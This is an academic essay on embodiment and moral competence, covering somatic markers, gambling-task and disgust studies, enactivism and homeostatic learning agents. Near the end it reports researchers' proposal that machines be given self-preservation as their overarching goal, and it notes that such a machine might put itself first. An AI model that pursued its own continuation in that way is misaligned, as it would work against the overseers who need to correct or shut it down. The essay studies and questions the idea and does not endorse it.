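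Van Grunsven accepts that human judges are fallible. In the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect, employers won 92 per cent of court cases, which worked against the equal treatment the law was meant to secure. She allows that software could help by flagging known patterns of bias for judges to examine. But she does not think that leaving the final decision to a human, as the European Union's AI Act requires, removes the danger of relying on software, because people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation.

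Part of her case rests on the enactivist claim that only a living being, which the world can help or harm, can perceive others in this way. A critic who rejects that claim could propose retraining the system as values change, though someone would then have to decide which changes to make. Her worry about how judges are trained is harder to answer, because it applies whether moral perception lies in a living body's engagement with others or in a well-trained network of neurons. Future judges may spend their time learning to work with software instead of learning to attend to the person in front of them, and if moral perception is a skill, they will lose it without practice. Fewer people would then be able to recognise when the software had misjudged someone.

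## Bodily feeling in moral judgement

Regret can teach a person something after she has acted, but several philosophers and neuroscientists think feeling plays a part in the judgement itself. By feeling they mean bodily changes such as a racing pulse, sweating palms or a tight stomach. On their view, if the nurse's stomach tightened when she saw the patient's hand on the bed rail, that was part of how she judged that she ought to stay. Someone whose body did not react this way would then judge badly, or perhaps make no moral judgements at all. Researchers have tested this by studying people with brain or nerve damage and by making healthy people feel sick.

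### How a somatic marker works

The neurologist Antonio Damasio started from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006), a critical review, describes the two best-known cases. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. He survived and seemed as intelligent as before, but he could no longer keep a job, took financial risks and fell out with his family. At least one critic disputes Damasio's account of Gage. A modern patient known as EVR lost the same region on both sides to a tumour. EVR did at least as well as other people on tests of memory, attention and social knowledge, yet kept choosing unsuitable friends and business partners.

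These patients also showed and felt little emotion where one would expect it. Damasio's group measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. A loud noise made the patients sweat normally, but pictures of mutilated bodies and social catastrophes did not, though they affected everyone else. Damasio (1996) proposed in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* that the missing emotion explained the bad decisions.

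According to his hypothesis, when the nurse, then a student, found the patient in tears, her brain stored the facts of that evening in several regions. The ventromedial cortex stored only a link between that kind of situation and the bodily state that went with it, a sinking stomach and a hot face. When she meets a similar situation and thinks of walking on to the next bed, she remembers the relevant facts and the link makes her brain recreate the bodily state, which marks that option as bad. She may feel the marker as an alarm, or it may steer her attention without her noticing. Either way, she has fewer options to think through, and she reasons about the remaining ones as anyone would. Someone without markers has to compare every option by logic alone, which is slow and leaves out much of what experience has taught.

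Damasio describes two ways in which the brain can recreate the state. In the "body loop", the stomach actually tightens, and nerves carry signals of the change to the brain areas that map the body. In the "as-if body loop", the ventromedial cortex signals to those areas directly, and they take on the pattern they would have had if the stomach had tightened. Damasio thinks that the body loop came first, in evolution and in each person's life, but that adults may use the as-if loop more often.

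### The gambling task

The patients' trouble was obvious in daily life, but for years no laboratory test could detect it, until Damasio's colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task. Players receive $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ.

| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
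|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | Gain $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Gain $250 |

The 44 healthy players sampled all the decks, drifted towards C and D, and settled on them about halfway through. The six patients with ventromedial damage went on choosing mostly from A and B until they had lost their loan and had to borrow more. In a later study, 12 healthy players began to sweat slightly in the seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. Seven patients never did, although they sweated normally when they lost money.

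The Iowa group then stopped players every ten cards to ask what they understood. Healthy players started to sweat before choosing from the bad decks, and started to avoid those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. Half of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them anyway. This finding matters most for moral competence because it shows that people can judge correctly without being moved to act on their judgement.

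Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group's open-ended questions had missed much of what players knew. They asked 20 healthy players more detailed questions after every 20 cards. Players who chose well could nearly always describe the decks reasonably accurately, and they described the good decks more reliably than they chose them. If players already know which decks are bad, the sweating may result from that knowledge and play no part in guiding the choice.

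The Iowa group replied that markers need not be unconscious, and that emotion could still explain why some people act on what they know and others do not. Dunn and colleagues see this as a retreat from the group's earlier emphasis on signals that come before knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, later measured skin responses while questioning players every ten cards. Most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and the skin responses before their choices did not differ between good and bad decks before then.

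The meaning of the sweating is also uncertain. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment with 96 students in which only the best-performing third sweated more before choosing a bad deck, although the middle third also learned to choose well. In another experiment, researchers rearranged the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and losses, and players then sweated more before choosing the good ones. They may simply have been reacting to the size of the stakes.

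A learner with no bodily signals can reproduce both patterns of play. Let it keep a value V for each deck and correct it after every card, much as the toy network corrected its prototype of betrayal:

new V = old V + a × (outcome − old V)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the latest card counts. Suppose the learner starts both values at zero and takes ten cards from deck B and ten from deck D, with the penalty on the fifth card each time. If a is 0.1, deck B ends with a value of about −9 and deck D with about 18, so the learner prefers D, as healthy players do. If a is 0.8, the penalty has almost no effect on the values by the tenth card. Deck B ends at about 100 and deck D at about 50, so the learner prefers B, as the patients do. Dunn and colleagues cite a more elaborate model in which the patients' choices also depended mainly on the most recent outcome.

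People may still have somatic markers, because the human brain could store V as a bodily reaction. But the card game cannot distinguish a bodily signal from any other kind of stored value. It also tests how well people look after their own money, which is quite different from making moral judgements.

### Judgements made of emotion

The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes a bolder claim, about morality itself. He builds on the nineteenth-century psychologist William James, who held that when we run from a bear, the running causes the fear, rather than the other way round. For Prinz, an emotion is a perception of a change in the body. It also carries information about the person's situation, because the body regularly changes in that way in similar situations. A frightened person perceives a pounding heart and, through it, danger.

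Prinz then uses emotions to explain moral judgement. Someone has a moral sentiment against stealing if she is disposed to feel anger or a similar emotion when others steal, and guilt or shame when she steals herself. Her judgement that a theft was wrong is one of these emotions, arising from that sentiment. She can also say calmly that tax fraud is wrong, much as she can call a familiar joke funny without laughing, as long as she still has the disposition to feel such emotions about it. Damasio's markers help people decide, but something else might help them instead. On Prinz's account, having these emotional dispositions is part of what it is to make a moral judgement, so a being without them could at most repeat other people's moral judgements.

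Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex offer a partial test. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), including Damasio, gave moral dilemmas to six people who had lost this region on both sides. The patients endorsed harmful acts such as pushing the man off the footbridge more often than other people did, but their answers to other kinds of moral dilemma were normal.

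Koenigs and colleagues called these answers "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Kahane and Shackel (2008) objected to the label. They argued that showing a utilitarian tendency requires sorting the dilemmas by their content, whereas the experimenters had sorted them by how people reacted. Utilitarians and their opponents do not disagree about every case that upsets people. The result is also hard to treat as evidence about competence, because many philosophers think that one should push the man, and if they are right, the damage improved the patients' judgement on that question.

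Other findings suggest a real loss. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, such patients tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect the agent's intentions, which nearly everyone counts as morally relevant. They would judge someone who tried and failed to poison a colleague leniently. However, this may have little to do with emotion, because the review also suggests that these patients have trouble thinking about anything that is not immediately present, including other people's intentions.

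The ultimatum game provides evidence that patients with ventromedial damage do not simply lack emotion. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that these patients reject more unfair offers than other people do, apparently because unfairness provokes them more. Prinz can then explain why most of their moral judgements are normal, since they can still get angry, but this also makes his theory harder to test on them.

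Bodily arousal accompanies reluctance to do harm. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites a study in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to a dilemma were less willing to endorse harming one person to benefit more people, while patients with ventromedial frontal damage endorsed it without any such response. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed the opposite pattern. They rejected harmful acts more often than healthy people did and sweated more while considering them. These findings don't show that the sweating influenced the verdict. The same brain process could produce both, in which case damage to the frontal lobes would disturb both.

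### Damage in infancy

The patients described so far grew up with intact brains and had already learned right from wrong. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues at Iowa described two young adults whose prefrontal damage dated from before they were 16 months old. Like patients whose damage occurred in adulthood, they had normal basic intelligence and behaved very badly towards others, but unlike those patients, they also reasoned poorly about hypothetical moral problems. They treated dilemmas mostly as a matter of avoiding punishment, which is the bottom of Kohlberg's scale. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a review, adds that people with such early damage go on behaving antisocially despite repeated attempts to correct them.

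The contrast fits the idea that people acquire moral knowledge through feelings. An adult who loses the ability to link situations with emotions keeps the moral knowledge those links helped to build, while a child who never had that ability does not acquire the knowledge. This dependence would be causal, though deep, since ordinary correction did not make up for the loss. However, the study had only two patients, and their brain injuries may have disrupted other kinds of learning. Both patients also had bodies that could tremble and sweat, so their cases cannot show how lacking a body would affect moral learning.

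### Disgust, dirt and a bitter drink

If bodily feeling is part of moral judgement, changing the feeling should change the judgement. Psychologists chose disgust for most experiments to test this because disgust doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. A bad smell can cause it, whereas anger usually involves the thought that somebody has done something wrong.

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) distinguishes three claims: that judging an act wrong produces disgust, that disgust makes people judge wrong acts more harshly, and that disgust can make a neutral act seem wrong. A critic of embodiment can accept the first, since the feeling might come after a purely cognitive judgement. The experiments mostly tested the second. Many were based on the theory of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued in 2001 that people condemn acts such as incest because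 they feel a flash of revulsion, and look for reasons afterwards.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson gave another reason to expect a connection between dirt and wrongdoing. In *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), they argued that people understand abstract matters through metaphors that come from bodily experience. It is generally better to be clean, healthy and standing up than filthy, ill and flat on the ground, so we speak of a clean record, a dirty trick and an upright citizen. Lakoff and Johnson think that people also reason with such metaphors. For example, someone who thinks of wrongdoing as contamination will want to keep offenders away from everyone else, while someone who thinks of it as a debt will want them to repay it. If people grasp moral purity through physical purity, then being in a dirty room or washing might affect what they condemn.

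In early experiments published in 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues found that people judged various misdeeds more harshly if the room smelled of "fart spray". People who sat at a filthy desk, remembered a disgusting experience or watched a revolting film scene also judged more harshly, but only if they paid close attention to their own bodies in general. In a companion study, people who washed their hands after the film judged less harshly than people who did not. Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz reported the largest effects in 2011. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet one or water, and asked how wrong it was to do things such as eat one's dead dog, take a bribe or shoplift. Those who had the bitter drink judged these acts much more harshly.

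Psychologists often express such a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In the bitter-drink study, d was 1.09 against water and 1.22 against the sweet drink. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.09 means that a random person from the bitter group would judge more harshly than a random person from the water group about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

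Other researchers who tested these effects found them to be smaller or absent. In 2014 David Johnson and colleagues repeated the hand-washing study with enough people to have a 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size, and found no effect. Landy and Goodwin then combined the results of 50 experiments, including unpublished ones.

| Studies | d (95% confidence interval) | Chance that the disgusted person is harsher |
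|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 (0.04 to 0.19) | 53% |
| Published only | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27) | 55% |
| Unpublished only | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.16) | 51% |
| Published, after correction | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.10) | 50% |

The last column again assumes bell curves. The correction deals with publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to leave failures unpublished. Results from small studies vary widely and should fall on both sides of the true average, but too many of the published ones fell on the high side. Landy and Goodwin therefore used a method that adds ten apparently missing studies on the low side and recalculates the average. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, so −0.01 is not an exact measurement. But the unpublished studies they found also suggest that the published average is too high.

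Before the correction, tastes and smells seemed to have the strongest effect, so the bitter drink was the best remaining candidate. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020), Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated that experiment 11 times, with 1,137 people in total. People rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness on average. On a scale of wrongness from 0 to 100, the average judgement was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. One analysis found the bitter group harsher than the water group, but disgust is a poor explanation because the group given the sweet drink, fruit punch, was just as harsh. The six stories did not measure severity very consistently, which could hide a small effect but is unlikely to hide one as large as the original. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in an online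 atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the study and records it as failed.

People who are easily disgusted tend to judge others' conduct more severely. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022) combined results from more than 72,000 people and found a correlation of 0.23, so differences in disgust account for about 5 per cent of the variation in severity. Landy and Goodwin point out that severity could instead lead to disgust. Someone strict about other people's conduct may notice more dog owners failing to clean up, and so encounter more disgusting things.

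They also describe an experiment in which participants read about someone who could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' judgements of what was right depended on which course they expected to do less harm, and much less on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. This is hard for Haidt and Prinz to explain, since they would expect the stronger feeling to determine the judgement.

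Still, the failed replications do less damage to embodied accounts of moral competence than it may seem. A bitter taste has no bearing on whether taking a bribe is wrong. Had the original results held up, they would have shown that the body can distort moral judgement, and a competent judge would be one who could ignore the taste. Damasio's nurse is different, because her stomach tightens in response to the patient's fear. People may be good at telling the two kinds of feeling apart. In one of Schnall's pilot studies, people who plunged an arm into a disgusting goo judged no more harshly than others. The researchers suggested that the source of the disgust had been too obvious to affect them.

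Lakoff and Johnson's theory could also still be right, since it is about how people acquire moral concepts and doesn't require a dirty desk to affect someone's moral judgement. On that reading, though, the body matters to morality chiefly because it supplied the metaphors, which people now learn from one another. A child understands "that was a dirty trick" well before she has made many comparisons of her own between tricks and dirty things.

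### Judging without signals from the body

A better test of the body's role is to study people whose brains receive fewer signals from it. North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, gave the gambling task to people with complete tetraplegia from an injury at the sixth vertebra of the neck. Their choices of deck and final sums were similar to those of matched healthy players. But after such an injury the brain still receives signals through hormones, the nerves of the face and the vagus nerve, which runs from the internal organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. North and O'Carroll suggested that these routes may matter at least as much as the spinal cord.

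Pure autonomic failure interrupts other routes of bodily feedback. It usually begins in middle age and destroys the nerves that make the heart race and the palms sweat, so the body no longer produces these reactions. Heims and colleagues, in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), tested patients with this disease. The patients had no trouble with the gambling task, and Dunn and colleagues report that the six who took it did better than the comparison group. They were also normal at recognising facial expressions, working out what other people were thinking and understanding social situations. They did worse only on a test that asked them to attribute emotions to people, which may depend more on having feelings of one's own.

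This comes close to the case that the substitution test requires. The patients have lost bodily arousal but kept most of what they learned with its help, and they seem to have lost very little competence. However, none of these tests measured moral judgement or how the patients treated other people. The one weak result also concerns an ability that the nurse needed at the bedside, though Heims and colleagues thought the result needed confirming.

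A few results support a role for bodily signals. Damasio's colleagues found that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces the signals that nerves send to the brain, did slightly worse at the gambling task, but they published this only as a conference abstract. In another study, epilepsy patients learned to avoid the bad decks when an implant stimulated the vagus nerve and gradually chose them more often when it did not, but their overall scores were the same either way.

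Damasio had already explained why losing these signals might make little difference. At the meeting where he presented his 1996 paper, the neuroscientist Barry Everitt asked whether interfering with people's bodily reactions would change how they gambled. Damasio answered that the body is actively involved while a person is growing up and in unusual situations. In most circumstances, he said, adults use the as-if loop and bypass the body entirely, so bodily changes should have relatively little effect on their decisions.

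This reply defends the hypothesis against the patient studies, but Dunn and colleagues object that nearly every negative result can now be explained away, either by some route that the disease left open or by the as-if loop. They can hardly imagine an experiment that would rule out all of these explanations. They also mention brain scans of 15 people with pure autonomic failure, which showed shrinkage in the insula and the anterior cingulate, two regions that help to represent the state of the body. If the as-if loop was making up for the missing signals, it was relying on damaged regions to do so.

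### A live body or a bodily code

With the as-if loop, Damasio gives up the claim that an adult needs a responsive body whenever she judges. The nurse could decide to stay with the patient without her stomach tightening, as long as her brain went into the state that a tight stomach would have caused. Prinz's theory can allow this too, since people can seem to perceive a bodily change that has not happened, as when they feel pain in an amputated limb. The remaining claim is that the nurse's brain can simulate a tight stomach because it received signals from real ones in the past and learned through experience to connect them with frightened patients.

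That history may be important for people without being necessary for every possible moral judge. All the patients in these studies had experienced decades of ordinary bodily feeling. Nobody has tested a person who never had any, and it is hard to see how such a person could survive. Damasio argues that brains already had a system for steering animals away from injury and towards food, and that evolution put it to use in social life. This explains well why human decisions involve the body, but it gives no reason why a mind with another origin could not use something else.

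Goldman's proposal preserves a little more of the original idea. He holds that the brain's own codes for bodily states are enough for embodiment, and he thinks the brain often reuses these codes for other purposes. The code for one's own nausea might also be used to recognise disgust on someone else's face, and perhaps to condemn a cruel joke. He accepts that embodiment does not require the body below the neck, so the results from the spinal and autonomic patients do not count against his view. He still holds that the code is bodily, so his view differs from one that allows any signal with the right effects.

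Some evidence suggests that this sort of reuse happens. Ghelfi and colleagues cite findings that the insula is involved in both physical and moral disgust, and that both activate the muscle that raises the upper lip. But one brain region can use different codes for different functions, and Landy and Goodwin note a dispute over whether the curled lip expresses nausea or is a deliberate sign of disapproval. The bitter drink result is also a problem for the simplest version of the proposal. If the code for nausea were an ingredient of moral condemnation, activating it with a foul taste should have made people noticeably harsher. Goldman could reasonably reply that the code must be connected to the act being judged, but then the connection explains much of what the code was supposed to explain.

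A functionalist can describe the somatic marker without mentioning the body, as a value learned from past outcomes that attaches to an option before deliberation is complete and makes the person more or less likely to pursue it. The learner in the card game had values learned from past outcomes, and an engineer could add the rest. This description leaves out how the marker feels, and Prinz would say that it leaves out the moral judgement too. But the studies of decision-making give him little support on that point, since Damasio allows markers to work without anyone feeling them.

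In adults, the evidence counts against the need for live signals from the body in the tasks researchers have used. It is compatible with a bodily code but does not show that the code has to be bodily, because nearly every result that fits Goldman's view would also fit a stored value. Damage to the ventromedial cortex does not help decide between the two, because it probably disrupts both. Dunn and colleagues describe one patient with frontal damage who failed the gambling task even though his emotional reactions to pictures were largely normal, which suggests that something other than missing markers can cause the failure.

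Dunn and colleagues suggest scanning people with spinal injuries while they play the card game, to see whether their good performance depends on the brain areas that map the body. It would be more informative to test people who have lost those areas but can still learn which choices turn out well, and to include moral cases as well as cards. If these people noticed a patient's fear and acted on it as reliably as anyone else, Goldman would have to give up the claim that people need a bodily code for this. If they did badly, a critic could still ask whether a different code would have worked, and testing them cannot settle that, because every human brain learned its codes in a body.

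## Living bodies, need and concern for others

Another signal may be able to replace a racing pulse, but the pulse often signals danger to a body that can be injured and die. Enactivists think that having such a body matters more to moral competence than any particular bodily feeling does. The nurse has to eat, sleep and avoid infection to stay alive, whereas the monitor that summons volunteers has nothing at stake. Enactivists think this is why the nurse, unlike the monitor, can care about the frightened patient.

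### From staying alive to caring

The argument starts with single cells. Varela and another biologist, Humberto Maturana, described a living cell as autopoietic, or self-producing. Its chemical reactions make the molecules that carry out those reactions, as well as the membrane that keeps them together. The philosopher Hans Jonas called the cell's situation "needful freedom". A cell is free of any particular matter, because it remains the same cell while constantly replacing its molecules, but it needs to keep replacing them to stay alive.

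Evan Thompson, in *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011), combines these ideas in the statement that living is "sense-making in precarious conditions". With two further premises about care and morality, they give an argument that only living things can be morally competent:

1. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself out of material from its surroundings, and it ceases to exist if it stops.
2. It can fail, because its surroundings change and do not always supply what it needs. Enactivists call this precariousness.
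3. Some events therefore help it to continue and others threaten it, so things can go well or badly for it, whatever an observer thinks.
4. If it can also detect whether its conditions are improving, and act accordingly, it treats things as good or bad for itself. This is sense-making.
5. Only a being for which things can go well or badly in this way can care about anything.
6. Moral competence requires caring about what happens to others.
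7. So only living things can be morally competent.

Thompson illustrates sense-making with bacteria that feed on sucrose. They swim straight ahead while the sugar level rises. When it falls, they tumble at random until they face a direction in which it rises again. Sucrose is food because of what the bacteria need and do, not because of its molecular structure.

Self-production alone would not be enough for this. Chemists have made tiny sacs that produce and repair their own membranes but have no metabolism, so they cannot adjust to their surroundings. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo calls the missing ability adaptivity, and Thompson agrees that a living thing needs it as well as autopoiesis.

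The first four steps are plausible for bacteria, though few people would say that a bacterium cares about sugar. Thompson (2007), in *Mind in Life*, argues that "where there is life there is mind", and that human minds are an enriched version of the organisation found in a cell. Even if this is right, it shows only that living things have something at stake. Step 5 is the further claim that only living things could have something at stake, so it needs its own argument. Thompson does not make this claim, and warns that the statement about sense-making is not meant to give necessary and sufficient conditions for living.

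### The organic view

Steve Torrance's *A Robust View of Machine Ethics* (2005) describes a position on which moral agency depends on sentience, the capacity to feel. A moral patient is a being that others must take into account for its own sake. On this position, every moral agent must also be a moral patient, only sentient beings are moral patients, and only organisms are sentient. A computer might decide each morning whether a ski run is safe to open, and people might loosely hold it accountable for a bad decision, but on this position it would not be a moral agent because it has no welfare of its own.

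Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* (2008), named this the organic view and argued that a moral agent has to be sentient because moral decisions require "empathic rationality", which involves identifying with others' experiences while deciding how to treat them. Torrance contrasted such an agent with an artificial one that knows other beings have feelings and can work out how its actions would affect them, but feels nothing itself.

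Torrance's reason for limiting sentience to organisms is that they organise and maintain themselves, while designers put machines together from outside. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, objects that this avoids giving living tissue special powers but still does not explain why a history of self-maintenance should produce experience. Plants also maintain themselves, and most people doubt that they feel anything.

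Torrance presents the organic view as worth taking seriously, but not as certainly true, and the view has always allowed for artificial organisms. The emphasis changed in later work, with Torrance (2014), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, tying moral status to the capacity for conscious satisfaction and suffering. Torrance says that a non-biological being would need features analogous to the physiological features that underlie these states in animals. A functionalist could accept that, and would ask what functions those features must perform.

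### From self-concern to concern for others

Step 6 requires concern for others, but the earlier steps provide only concern for oneself. Two bacteria in a drop of sugar water compete for the sugar, and every molecule one absorbs is lost to the other. The nurse's own survival also did not depend on the patient's peace of mind.

Jonas wrote that "life can be known only by life", and Thompson agrees that people can recognise other organisms as having needs because they have needs themselves. This might help explain how the nurse notices that the patient is in trouble, but noticing isn't enough for concern, since a torturer has to notice the same thing.

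Weichold and Candiotto (2023), in *The ethics of sense-making*, describe an imaginary man called Lior who meets the requirements of the first five steps. Lior thinks that life is about getting what one wants, sees other people only as means to it, and is not moved to help when they suffer. Having a life to lose is therefore not sufficient for caring about others. It might still be necessary if concern for others is an extension of concern for oneself, but then enactivists have to explain what extends that concern to others. Some of them try to explain it through participatory sense-making, in which people create meaning by interacting.

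Varela's Buddhist idea that compassion arises as people stop clinging to the self suggests a different explanation, but it fits awkwardly with the argument from life. Jonas's organism is constantly occupied with keeping itself going. If compassion depends on becoming less occupied with oneself, self-concern looks more like an obstacle to moral competence than its source. Varela could reply that people need a self to protect before they can learn to cling to it less. That would be a claim about how people develop, and it would not rule out moral competence in a being that was never much concerned with itself.

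### From what organisms value to what they ought to value

The fact that something is good for a living thing does not settle whether anyone ought to promote it. A cancer cell maintains itself and adapts to its surroundings, and a new blood vessel is good for it, but this gives nobody a reason to supply one. Hutto makes this general objection to Di Paolo and several other recent enactivists. He thinks they would have to look outside enactivism to get from describing conduct to prescribing it.

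Gallagher replies that Varela did look outside. Varela considered Mencius's view that people are naturally disposed to goodness and need only cultivate it, but was not satisfied with it. Gallagher adds that enactivists should not be satisfied either, because nothing in their principles makes a natural disposition good. Varela instead chose a Buddhist standard, the relief of suffering, which does not follow from enactivism either. But Gallagher suggests that facts about how people act may still constrain what an ethical theory can reasonably claim. For example, if people mostly act well through practised insight, a theory that required deliberation before every act would be a poor guide.

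This is a good defence of Varela, but it weakens the case for restricting moral competence to living things. If the standard comes from a tradition of thought, a being without a metabolism might be able to learn it too.

Weichold and Candiotto use "sense-making" for the constant activity of interpreting one's surroundings so that some things stand out as important. Suppose a neighbour says your way of cleaning the shared stairs is useless. You might hear an insult, an invitation to talk, or a reason to check whether your method works. This interpreting usually happens without thinking, but Weichold and Candiotto argue that people can become aware of it and change it, and that holding them responsible for it is often helpful.

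Their more serious example is a policeman in Denmark who has just interviewed a refugee with a good chance of asylum. On his way out, the refugee mumbles that he first entered the European Union in Greece. The policeman could ignore the remark, but he cares about correct procedure above everything else, so he enters it in the database and the refugee is deported to Greece. On their account, we can criticise the policeman for what he let stand out in the situation as well as for recording the remark.

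This is a useful addition to ethics, since the nurse's colleagues can surely be at fault for never noticing fear. But it does not derive an "ought" from the nature of life. Weichold and Candiotto judge ways of making sense by the joy or suffering they lead to, whether they express a virtue, and whether they treat people as mere resources. These standards are all familiar from other ethical theories, and Weichold and Candiotto leave open which is best. Responsibility also requires more than being alive. A bacterium makes sense of sugar but cannot reconsider how it does so, and a critic will describe the ability to reconsider as cognitive.

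### Need as a control problem

A critic can restate need itself without mentioning life. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, but the theory does not say what makes anything rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose an answer based on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar close to their ideal values, or set points. They define an animal's drive, D, as its distance from those set points. In a simple version with two variables,

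D = √[(deficit 1)² + (deficit 2)²] and reward = D before − D after

Suppose an animal is short of water by 6 units and of food by 8. Its drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. A meal that removes the food deficit lowers the drive to 6, so the reward is 4. If the animal were not thirsty, the same meal would reduce its drive from 8 to 0, for a reward of 8. Keramati and Gutkin want this result because other urgent needs make food less rewarding.

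They also prove that an animal that maximises reward will keep its body as close as possible to the set points, as long as it values early rewards more than late ones. Consider two ways of getting from a drive of 10 to a drive of 6 in two steps:

| Drive at each stage | Rewards | Simple total | Total if the second reward counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 6 | 8, then −4 | 4 | 6 |
| 10, 18, 6 | −8, then 12 | 4 | −2 |

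An animal that cared equally about both rewards would have no preference between these routes, even if a drive of 18 was likely to kill it, but one that discounts the future prefers the safe route.

The theory also covers needs that have not arisen yet. In one experiment, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to compensate. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that learned only from reductions in drive did the same.

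On this account, sense-making is a cognitive property. Treating something as good for oneself means registering that it reduces D, or will reduce it, and acting on that. The account specifies the information and the processing in advance, and the regulated variable could equally be the charge in a battery.

### When helping pays

Concern for others can enter the same calculation. Give the agent a coupled drive that includes a partner's drive, multiplied by a weight w:

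coupled drive = own drive + w × partner's drive

Suppose the hungry and thirsty animal has one meal, and its partner is short of food by 8 but not thirsty. Eating the meal reduces the animal's own drive by 4. Giving it away reduces the partner's drive by 8, which counts as 8w. Helping is the better choice if 8w is greater than 4, which means w is greater than 0.5. In general, w must be greater than the fall in the animal's own drive from keeping the food, divided by the fall in the partner's drive from receiving it.

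If the partner is also thirsty, by 6 units, the meal reduces its drive only from 10 to 6, so helping is worthwhile only if w is greater than 1. An agent with a weight of 0.6 would feed a partner who was only hungry but not one who was also thirsty, although the second is worse off. A formula that describes appetite quite well is therefore a poor guide to whom one should help. Coupling can give the agent a motive to help, but the agent would still need to learn how to weigh other people's claims.

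### Agents with something to lose

Some researchers hope to build machines that have needs of their own. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Damasio and the neuroscientist Kingson Man point out that engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They propose that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as its overarching goal, as organisms do. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect that a robot able to sense threats to its existence will develop an "artificial equivalent of feeling" that guides it away from those threats.

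An article from USC Dornsife, Damasio's college at the University of Southern California, connects this to morality. It compares existing AI systems to sociopaths because they feel nothing about other people's pain, and adds that human sociopaths at least fear what might happen to themselves. But the comparison counts against vulnerability alone as a remedy, since human sociopaths have vulnerable bodies and can fear for themselves yet feel little concern for anyone else. A machine that feared for itself might likewise put itself first.

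Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested what else a self-regulating agent needs before it will help. They took the idea from capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh. In the simplest simulation, one agent had food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner, who could do nothing. The agent was rewarded when its drive fell. If its drive depended only on its own energy, it rarely passed the food, even when it could observe the partner's energy. When the partner's drive was added to its own with a weight of 0.5, the agent shared. An agent that had this coupling but could not observe its partner passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. An agent that could also observe its partner was better at passing food when the partner was low on energy.

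In a harder version, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner at the other. It also had to infer the partner's energy from an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that both agents' bodies produced in the same way. The agent learned to decode its own expressions and then applied this decoder to its partner's. For comparison, Yoshida and Man left the decoder untrained in some runs. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents stayed alive. The ranges cover two ways of presenting the partner's expression to the agent.

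| What the agent has | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of the partner only | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

Coupling had the largest effect, and learning to read the partner increased that effect. Yoshida and Man did not expect coupling to help when the decoder was untrained, and could not fully explain why it did.

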